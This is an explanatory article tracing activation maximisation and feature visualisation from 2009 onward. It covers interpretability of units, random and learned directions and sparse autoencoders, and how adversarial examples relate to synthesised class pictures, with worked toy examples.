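# Activation maximisation and feature visualisation: synthesising inputs that excite neurons, from 2009 to class prototypes

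## The idea and the first attempts, 2009 to 2013

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying trained neural networks, most often networks that sort photographs into categories. A researcher picks one part of the network, starts from an image of noise or plain grey, and has an algorithm change the pixels little by little until that part responds as strongly as possible. Researchers call the practice feature visualisation when they treat the result as a picture of what that part detects, though many authors use the two names interchangeably.

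The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while they recorded from cells in its visual cortex, and found one that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present activation maximisation as the counterpart of that experiment for artificial networks. With an artificial network, researchers can use calculus to find how to change any image to get a stronger response, instead of guessing which images to try. The final images seldom look like the photographs the network normally works on, so finding the image that excites a unit most does not by itself show what the unit does.

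### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The image is an array of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so an image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. Each unit computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies the outputs of the layer below by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position of the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

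The last layer has one unit per category, or class. Its output is a raw score called the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A final formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Writing S_c for the logit of class c,

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The results are positive and add up to 1.

Training a network means finding good weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient, and training repeatedly moves the weights a short way against it.

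### Changing the image while the weights stay fixed

Backpropagation can also adjust a network's input while the weights stay fixed. In *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* (1986), Williams described this as the third of three problems involving an input, a set of weights and an output. Running the network forwards finds the output from the input and weights, training finds the weights from the input and output, and backpropagating to the input finds an input that produces a given output with given weights. He trained a tiny text-to-speech network on seven words, including "can", "car" and "war", then froze it and ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. This worked, although he pointed out that the problem generally has more than one solution. In *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989), Linden and Kindermann likewise found that the answer depends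 on where in the input space the search starts.

Both papers fix an output and look for an input that matches it. Activation maximisation drops the target and looks for the largest response available. If f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for input x, the aim is

x* = argmax f(x)

which reads "the x for which f(x) is largest", and the standard way to approach it is to repeat the update

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

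where ∂f/∂x is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels and η is a small step size. The procedure has no guarantee of reaching the highest peak. It climbs from wherever it starts and stops at a local maximum.

A toy network with two input pixels illustrates the step. Let the input be x = (0.5, 0.2). Two hidden units compute a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the unit under study computes f = 3a − b. For this input a = 0.8, b = 0.7 and f = 1.7. Since a and b are both positive, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂x₁ = 3·2 − 1 = 5 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 3·(−1) − 1 = −4, so brightening the first pixel raises f and brightening the second lowers it. With η = 0.1 and the weights held fixed, the new input is (0.5 + 0.5, 0.2 − 0.4) = (1.0, −0.2), and f rises to 5.8.

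The toy example also shows two difficulties that real searches share. First, the second pixel is now negative, but brightness values in an ordinary image file are never negative. Second, f can grow without limit, because doubling both pixels doubles f, so the ascent could continue forever by increasing the contrast. The search therefore needs a limit on the size of x, usually measured by the norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Scaling (1.0, −0.2) back to the norm of the starting input, about 0.54, gives (0.53, −0.11) and f = 3.06. So only about a third of the rise from 1.7 to 5.8 came from improving the pattern, and the rest came from increasing the norm.

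Berkes and Wiskott (2002), in *Applying Slow Feature Analysis to Image Sequences Yields a Rich Repertoire*, had already used a limit of this kind on a simpler model, whose outputs were quadratic functions of 16-by-16-pixel patches. They looked for the best input among those whose norm equalled the average over the training data, so that it would be representative of typical inputs. They cautioned that the optimal stimuli give only a first hint of how a unit responds. Most of their optimal stimuli looked like a small patch of light and dark stripes at a particular angle, but when they slid the stripes sideways, the response never dropped by more than 20%. The exact position of the stripes therefore hardly mattered to these units, though someone who saw only the optimal image might well conclude that it did.

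### Dataset examples and attribution

A more obvious way to find images that excite a unit is to run a large collection through the network and keep those with the highest activations, known as dataset examples. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), the report that gave activation maximisation its name, started from this method and described two problems with it. It is unclear how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and inspecting an example rarely reveals which part of it caused the high activation. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an image of a bird on a branch, where the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. They add that the most informative image may be missing from the collection.

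Synthesis avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the algorithm adds to the image only what raises the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) make it their main argument for optimisation that it separates what causes a response from what merely correlates with the cause. They also acknowledge that dataset examples are varied and cover every level of activation, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme case. I would add that dataset examples, unlike synthesised ones, are ordinary inputs.

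Attribution starts from an existing image and identifies which parts of it mattered. Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Fill in the Blanks*, call this a local question and contrast it with the global question of what input would produce a given activation. The two methods use almost the same mathematics. In the toy network, the gradient at (0.5, 0.2) is (5, −4). Attribution uses this gradient to judge that the first pixel has slightly more influence than the second. Activation maximisation uses it to take a step, then recomputes the gradient at the new input and repeats this until little of the starting image remains.

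### Digits and small patches

Before 2009, researchers could easily inspect the first layer of a network. A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights form an image, and these images tended to show pen strokes or edges. Researchers had no equally convenient way to inspect higher layers, and Erhan and his co-authors at the Université de Montréal wanted one.

They studied two kinds of network that learn from images without labels. A deep belief network is a stack of probabilistic models, each of which learns the statistics of the layer below it. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy. The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels (the MNIST collection, expanded with random elastic distortions) and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

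They posed the problem x* = argmax f(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ, for a fixed norm ρ, where the activation f(x) is the unit's total input plus its bias, before the nonlinear function. For a first-layer unit, this problem has an exact solution. The activation is w·x + b, with w the weights and b the bias, and among all inputs of norm ρ it is largest at x = ρw/‖w‖, which is the weight image rescaled. The method therefore reproduces the pictures people already used for the first layer, which is a decent reason to try it on higher layers.

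For the second and third layers they searched numerically, starting each pixel at a random value between 0 and 1. After every gradient step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and they stopped once the activation had nearly stopped rising. They let individual pixels go outside the range of real images. When they tried keeping pixels within that range on the digits, the results got worse.

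Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced what the report calls pseudo-digits. In the networks trained on natural image patches, the belief network's second layer produced gratings, and some of the autoencoder's units produced corners. The belief network's first-layer weights had looked poor, and the authors remark that they might have dismissed the model as bad if they had looked only at that layer.

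They ran each search from nine random starts. Most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar peak activations. This surprised them, because the mathematics of a third-layer unit gives no reason to expect a single dominant peak. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units in these networks do tend to have one. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and measured all the other units. After correcting for units that respond to nearly everything, they found that each pattern mostly excited its own unit.

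The agreement between starts makes it less likely that the picture is an accident of the search, but it does not establish that the unit responds to only one kind of thing. All nine searches began from the same kind of noise and may have reached the same maximum while missing others. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) later presented pictures of eight different types of image that all activate a single "grocery store" unit. The 2009 researchers themselves found that on patches of 20 by 20 pixels the searches no longer converged on one answer. They suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew.

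The report also compared activation maximisation with sampling from the belief network while holding one unit switched on. The samples looked like whole digits, while the optimised images looked more like parts of digits. The authors thought the optimised images might describe the individual unit more accurately, since many other units help to shape a sample, but they acknowledged that they had no objective measure to settle the question.

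### From hidden units to named classes

Two years later, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) came closer to checking what neurons detect, using a much larger network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron on 37,000 labelled images to see whether any separated faces from other things. The best neuron was 81.7% accurate, whereas answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best neuron was only 72.5% accurate.

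They visualised the face neuron with the 48 test images that activated it most and with a synthesised input of fixed norm, and both showed faces. They regarded the two methods as complementary because the top images may reflect noise and the optimisation may get stuck at a local optimum. The synthesised picture agreed with a measurement on real photographs, which the Montréal report could not show. But this was a favourable case, because they picked the neuron for being good at detecting faces. The neuron also got nearly one image in five wrong, and a picture of a face does not show which ones.

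With a labelled classifier there is no need to hunt for the right neuron, because each class has its own unit in the last layer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made use of this. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and they trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of the time. Its first guess was wrong for 39.7% of validation images, a slightly better result than the one previously published for a single network of similar design. For a class c they looked for the image I that solves

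argmax S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the squared norm (an L2 penalty). They started from an image of zeros. Because they had subtracted the average training image from all the data, zero stood for that average, and they added it back at the end.

A penalty replaces the hard limit of 2009, with a similar effect. Where the score is roughly linear with gradient g, the best image is g/(2λ), so λ changes the contrast but not the pattern. The penalty is also the same for any rearrangement of an image's pixels, so it cannot favour a smooth surface over speckle. A regulariser is any penalty or procedure that steers the search towards natural-looking images, and this one is weak. Stronger ones followed within a few years.

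Even so, the pictures were recognisable, and the authors observed that one image could combine several aspects of a class's appearance. The class logit was already a workable target ten years before the prototypes of Tagade and Rumbelow, which maximise it under different constraints. It is less clear whether such a picture shows a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that images made with early regularisers often scatter several fragments of a bell pepper across the frame. The network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or the fragments may come from pixel-by-pixel optimisation, which can easily raise the score by adding more of them. The picture alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

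Simonyan and his co-authors also used the same gradient for attribution. They computed it once for a photograph, took its absolute size at each pixel, and called the result a saliency map. They used these maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error was 46.4% and the winner's was 29.9%. The class pictures had no comparable score, so readers had to judge them by eye.

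### The logit or the probability

Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the class probability, which is the classifier's final output, but found the results less visually prominent. They reasoned that a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others.

For example, with three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.665. The table shows two ways to raise that probability.

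| Change | Logits | Probability of the first class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 |
| Raise the first logit by 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 |
| Lower both other logits by 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 0.844 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in the last two rows, so both give 0.844. We can't tell from this probability alone whether the image gained evidence for the first class or lost evidence for the others. The distinction matters a lot when synthesising an image, because the probability can rise through lost evidence for the other classes without adding anything that looks like the first.

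The gradient leads to the same conclusion. The slope of log P_c is 1 − P_c with respect to the class's own logit and −P_k with respect to the logit of each rival k. At logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first belonging to class c, the slopes are 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. The two negative slopes sum to −0.335, so by this measure lowering the rivals' logits matters exactly as much as raising the class's own. This is true for any set of logits.

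Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they were less sure of the reason. The softmax may simply be harder to optimise through, since the gradient of the probability contains an extra factor of P_c, which is 0.001 at the start of a search over 1,000 equally likely classes. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor. The Distill article calls this the LogSumExp trick, after the term that it subtracts from the logit. In the group's experience, the trick seemed no better than using the raw probability, which counts somewhat against tiny gradients as the whole explanation, though they reported this only as an impression. They also found that the problem goes away under very strong regularisation with a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce realistic images, and that the probability then becomes a fairly principled objective.

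Most researchers still maximise the logit. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, do so for the reason given in 2013. They apply the method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

A drawback of maximising the logit, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in the survey, is that it does not keep the scores of rival classes down. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, since the animals look alike, and may excite it more. If the hartebeest logit were 12 and the impala logit 13, with all others far below, the network would give "hartebeest" a probability of 0.27 and classify the image as an impala.

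## Szegedy et al.'s first finding: single neurons look no more meaningful than random directions

Every search so far has tried to maximise the activation of a single unit. Unlike a class logit, a hidden unit has no label, and it need not represent just one thing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether hidden units deserve this attention. Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the 2009 report, was a co-author.

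Let φ(x) be the list of activations in one layer for the image x. With three units it might be (2, 0, 5). To study unit i, earlier researchers had looked for the image

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ over x in I

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", and e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The result is just the activation of unit i, so e₃ = (0, 0, 1) gives 5. Szegedy and his co-authors replaced e_i with a list of random weights v:

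x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩ over x in I

If v = (0.6, −0.5, 0.6), the same image scores 4.2. If units were special, we would expect the images that score highest for a unit to have something recognisable in common, and those that score highest for a random direction to look unrelated.

The group first tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, then on AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. For each unit or direction, they displayed a row of top-scoring images. They described one MNIST unit as sensitive to a lower round stroke, and one random direction as sensitive to a lower left loop. Both kinds of row also looked meaningful to them on AlexNet. They concluded that the units are no better for inspecting a layer than a random basis (a full set of directions, as many as there are units), and that the semantic information lies in the space as a whole. They saw a parallel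 in word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, where directions encode relations between words. These vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the whole space, so a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything.

### Where the images came from

The rows show dataset examples, not synthesised pictures, although the two formulas look like activation maximisation. The set I contains real images that the network did not train on (the MNIST test set and the ImageNet validation set), and the "argmax" is found by sorting them. The paper's only synthesised images are its adversarial examples, which are photographs that an optimiser has altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them.

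The timeline of earlier work in *Feature Visualization* credits the 2013 paper with adversarial examples and notes that it visualises with dataset examples. Later authors who cite the paper as a precursor can therefore mean different things. Some mean the search over pixels, which adversarial examples share with activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* treats adversarial examples as what feature visualisation produces without a regulariser. Other authors mean the question of whether a single unit is the right thing to look at, which the paper raised without synthesising any inputs.

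The comparison uses ordinary inputs, but only those that produce the highest activations, and Szegedy et al. acknowledged that such an analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest.

### Why top images can mislead

The evidence for "no distinction" is weak. For the digits, it consists of four units and four random directions. Szegedy et al. judged the rows themselves, knowing which were which, and did not count how many units or directions produced a coherent row. Some rows in both digit figures consist almost entirely of twos, which would share a stroke however they were chosen.

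A more general reason to expect coherent rows from random directions is that a direction can inherit its apparent meaning from one strong unit. Suppose unit A responds to wheels with values up to 9, unit B responds to grass with values up to 2, and the random direction is 0.6A + 0.8B. A then contributes up to 5.4 and B at most 1.6, so the images that score highest along this direction will mostly show wheels.

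| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorry on a verge | 8 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Bicycle | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Pram | 7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Meadow | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Distant car | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direction gives more weight to grass than to wheels, yet its top three images are the same three that excite unit A most. Someone who saw only those three would call it a wheel direction. The mixture first shows at the fourth image, where a meadow ranks above a distant car.

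A single unit can still dominate in a real layer, though this is harder because the layer has hundreds of units. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction of length 1 gives each unit a weight of around 1/16, positive or negative. If an image sets 25 units to an activation of 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 5/16, positive or negative. A single unit with an activation of 10 contributes about 10/16, so it still largely determines where the image ranks.

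### Counting before and after a rotation

A fairer test would count meaningful directions and score each one on far more than its top few images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues devised such a test in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

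For each unit k, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. Calling the marked region M_k and the region that people labelled with concept c L_c, the score is

IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|

or "intersection over union", the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both sums running over the images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the dogs cover 140 and the two overlap on 60, the score is 60/180, or 0.33. Bau and his co-authors counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and they summarised a layer by the number of different concepts its units detect.

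That threshold is low. When the two regions are equally large, an overlap of about 8 pixels in 100 is enough. The paper reports that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks. Raters also judged whether the labels described each unit's top image patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

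To test the 2013 claim, they took the 256 units of that last layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places and replaced them with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, which amounts to rotating the space of activations. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors than the original. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and the network then classifies every image exactly as before. In a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained a network's upper layers on the rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and interpretability fell in both. So the information does lie in the space as a whole, as Szegedy and colleagues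 had said, but in these networks the units are far better places to look for it than random directions.

The longer account also contains a case much like the wheel example. The best random direction for heads had top image patches that looked highly consistent, but across the whole collection it matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did. This may be why careful researchers who looked at top images saw no difference between single units and random directions.

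The measure behind the 80% figure misses any direction that responds to something people would recognise but Broden has no label for. It also counts distinct concepts, so part of the drop could come from several rotated directions detecting the same concept. Not every network behaves like AlexNet, either. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the same kind of test inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, two later convolutional networks. To the authors' surprise, the share of interpretable units there tended to rise with rotation away from the original units.

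*Feature Visualization* reports an experiment that readers sometimes attribute to the 2013 paper, in which images were synthesised for random directions and shown beside dataset examples. In its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than units. They give no figure for either rate, and they hand-picked the directions on display for being interpretable, so the images show that interpretable random directions exist but not how common they are.

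### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit can be easier to interpret than a random direction and still be hard to interpret. The Distill article shows a unit of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Network Dissection may not reveal this, because it keeps only the best-matching label for each unit and would count a unit that detects both cats and cars as one detector. A synthesised picture can show only the cat, or mix cat and car into something that no photograph contains.

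One explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features, or properties of its input, to represent than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how this can arise in small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but stored more than two, with some interference between them, when each was rarely active.

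Three features and two units are enough to see how this works. Let the units take negative as well as positive values, and store the features as three directions 120° apart:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | −1 |

An image of a cat produces the activations (0.87, 0.5). The dot product of these activations with each feature's direction estimates how much of that feature is present. This gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, and a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero removes the two errors. An image with both a cat and a car produces (0, 1), which gives only 0.5 for each. The scheme therefore works well as long as cats and cars seldom appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, both appear in one image in 10,000.

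The second unit is polysemantic, since it outputs 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car. It outputs 1 when both are present, so activation maximisation on this unit favours an image that combines them. A search along the cat direction favours an image without a car, because adding one lowers the reading from 1 to 0.5. If superposition causes a unit's mixed responses, images synthesised for the right directions should be cleaner than images synthesised for units. The toy networks show that training can produce superposition, but they do not establish that it explains the mixed responses to cats and cars in GoogLeNet, and someone would still have to find the right directions.

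### Learning the directions

The authors of the Distill article wrote in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions. The usual tool is now the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns directions from a layer's activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns the list of activations e into a longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds e from z:

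z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)

e ≈ W_dec z + b_pre

The W's are learned weight matrices, the b's are constants and σ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction in the original layer, given by one column of W_dec. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at or near zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each image with few directions. The method had spread through work on language models before *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and similar papers applied it to vision transformers.

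There is fair evidence that well-chosen directions are easier to interpret than individual neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automatic measure, checked against human judgements, of how alike the images that most activate a unit look, and found directions that scored higher than individual neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested 481 people. They saw nine real images that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction, and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Across three experiments on two convolutional networks, people did better with learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which is related to the sparse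 autoencoder but simpler, and allows only non-negative components.

This result is consistent with the rotation test, in which Bau and colleagues compared units with random directions. Colin and his co-authors instead compared units with directions that an algorithm had chosen to summarise the layer well. In AlexNet-like networks, then, units tend to be more interpretable than random directions but can be less interpretable than learned ones.

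*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relatively few neurons carry the computations it traces in language models. It argues that it is prudent to learn what researchers can from single neurons before turning to learned directions. It also calls for every new method of learning directions to be compared with plain neurons, a comparison that many papers omit.

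### Pictures of learned directions

Running activation maximisation on a latent takes one extra step. The image passes through the network and then through the encoder, and the gradient flows back through both to the pixels. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, gives a complete example. He took a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and fine-tuned it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. He then trained an autoencoder on the 512 activations just before the final layer, minimising

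‖A − Â‖² + λ₁‖Z‖₁

where A holds the activations for all the training images, Â holds the rebuilt ones and ‖Z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. Training ran for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, with λ₁ = 0.001 and an initial learning rate of 0.001.

To picture latent l, he started from random noise and maximised

z_l(x) − λ_L2‖x‖² − λ_TV TV(x)

The first penalty is the one Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013. TV(x), the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it discourages speckle. Before each step, the procedure also padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 8, scaled and rotated it slightly at random, and cropped it back to 224 by 224 pixels, so that the result would not depend on exact pixel positions.

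Flovik's encoder has no nonlinear function σ, so each latent is a weighted sum of the 512 units plus a constant. The target therefore has the same form, ⟨φ(x), v⟩, as in the 2013 paper, but v is learned rather than random, and the input is found by searching over pixels rather than sorting photographs. Without σ a latent can be negative, and Flovik ranks latents by the absolute value of their average for a class. If that average is negative, the search has to minimise the latent to show what it represents.

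Flovik's published example is a latent that is strongly active for golf balls. The image develops from noise through vague circles to something with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. The result is clear enough, but this is an easy case because the autoencoder found one dominant latent for each of only ten classes, so a picture of the golf-ball logit might look much the same. For a harder case, a latent that responds to towers in both churches and old petrol pumps, the paper shows real test images instead. Flovik also tested whether the latents matter to the classifier. When he reduced the weights that depend on the dominant church latent, accuracy on churches fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the latent matters, but it does not test whether the synthesised picture describes it correctly.

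Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could understand latents from autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Each autoencoder had ten latents for every unit, with 38 active at a time. For each latent, participants saw a synthesised image, nine real images that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. They then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to respond, or described in words what it represents. The analysis included 377 people. Scores on the clicking task, where 50 is chance, ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a transformer of similar size trained on labelled images.

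People can evidently learn something about latents from this material, but they saw all three kinds of evidence together, so we can't tell from the scores what the synthesised image contributed. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they understood the latents. When describing latents in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking scores and the least agreement between descriptions. A picture may likewise make viewers confident that they understand a latent when they don't.

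Neither study compares synthesised pictures of latents with those of single units, so neither shows whether the pictures have become clearer. *ADAPT* (2026) extends the search to latents of language models, where the input is a prompt rather than an image.

Agreeing on a measure of clarity is also hard. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a score from language-model research to vision. One language model reads captions of image patches together with a latent's activations and guesses what the latent represents. A language model then uses that guess to predict the latent's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Chiaburu and colleagues validated the score in a study with people, then compared it with the usual measures for autoencoders, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and how distinct the directions are. The usual measures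 did not correlate with the new score or with one another, so an autoencoder that does well on one of them may still have latents that people cannot interpret.

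## Szegedy et al.'s second finding: small changes that flip the answer, and why they spoil synthesised pictures

Searching over pixels for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction often produces one that people can't interpret. The adversarial examples in the 2013 paper help to explain why. Szegedy and colleagues altered correctly classified photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet the network gave a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

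### Finding a small change that flips the answer

Let x be an image whose m values all lie between 0 and 1, and let l be the wrong label that the researchers want. They looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]^m

The label itself gives a search nothing to follow, because it jumps from one class to another instead of changing gradually. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a term that does change gradually:

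minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r in [0, 1]^m

The loss is −log P_l, which falls as the network becomes more confident of label l, and c sets how heavily the search penalises moving away from the photograph. If c is too large, r stays near zero and the label doesn't change, but if c is too small, the label changes and the image changes more than necessary. Szegedy et al. therefore ran the search for a series of values of c. The paper describes the goal as the minimum c that gives label l, but a larger c keeps r smaller, so the right value is the largest that still gives label l.

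For each value of c, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a gradient method that estimates the function's curvature from recent steps and keeps every pixel within its allowed range. It finds a close adversarial example, though not necessarily the closest.

They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′_i − x_i)²/n). The average over 64 images for AlexNet was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They chose the published examples at random, and AlexNet classified the altered version of each as an ostrich. They report finding a misclassified altered image for every sample and every network they studied.

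On MNIST digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to 0%. Larger random changes did far less damage, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. With noise of 0.1, still larger than the adversarial distortion, neither small network made any errors on its training digits.

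### Do the same changes fool other networks?

An adversarial change might work because of a quirk in one network's weights, or because of something that many networks learn from the same kind of data. To find out which, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half, and network C, the same size as A, on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The researchers then altered the test digits to fool one network and tested the other two on them.

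| Test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| With random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, change enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C, change enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
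| With random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, changes made for one network transferred weakly to a network trained on the other half of the data, causing error rates of only 5.1% to 8.2%, a few points more than random noise. The search stops almost as soon as the network it targets misclassifies the image, so a network with a slightly different boundary between classes will often be unaffected. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size still had almost no effect.

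Szegedy et al. also compared six models of different designs trained on the same digits. When digits altered to fool one model were given to another, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights. Similar models evidently share more of these weaknesses than dissimilar ones do.

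### Nearly the same search as activation maximisation

Since the loss is −log P_l, minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l) is the same as maximising

log P_l(x + r) − c|r|

Simonyan and colleagues made their class pictures by maximising S_c(I) − λ‖I‖². Like the formula for adversarial examples, this one rewards evidence for a class and penalises distance from a starting image. The adversarial search starts from a photograph, uses the log-probability, and penalises distance as heavily as possible without losing the target label. The search for class pictures starts from the average image, uses the logit, and can move further from its starting point.

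Adversarial examples reveal a problem for synthesised pictures. They show that an image with a high "ostrich" score, but no visible ostrich, lies very close to almost any photograph. Gradient ascent moves in the direction that raises the score most for a given amount of change, so nothing steers it away from such images. A search for a dog that starts from noise can therefore end in an image that still looks like noise but that the network classifies as a dog. This image still meets the search's objective, because the formula has no term for whether the image looks like a dog.

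Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how little searching this takes. They generated random noise images for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class. Averaged over the classes, the network then gave 75.3% of the images a probability of at least one half for the chosen class. The success rate ranged from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Longer searches that start from a photograph have a similar result. According to Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, maximising a class score on a standard convolutional network generally produces a grainy version of the original image.

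### The linear account: many small changes that add up

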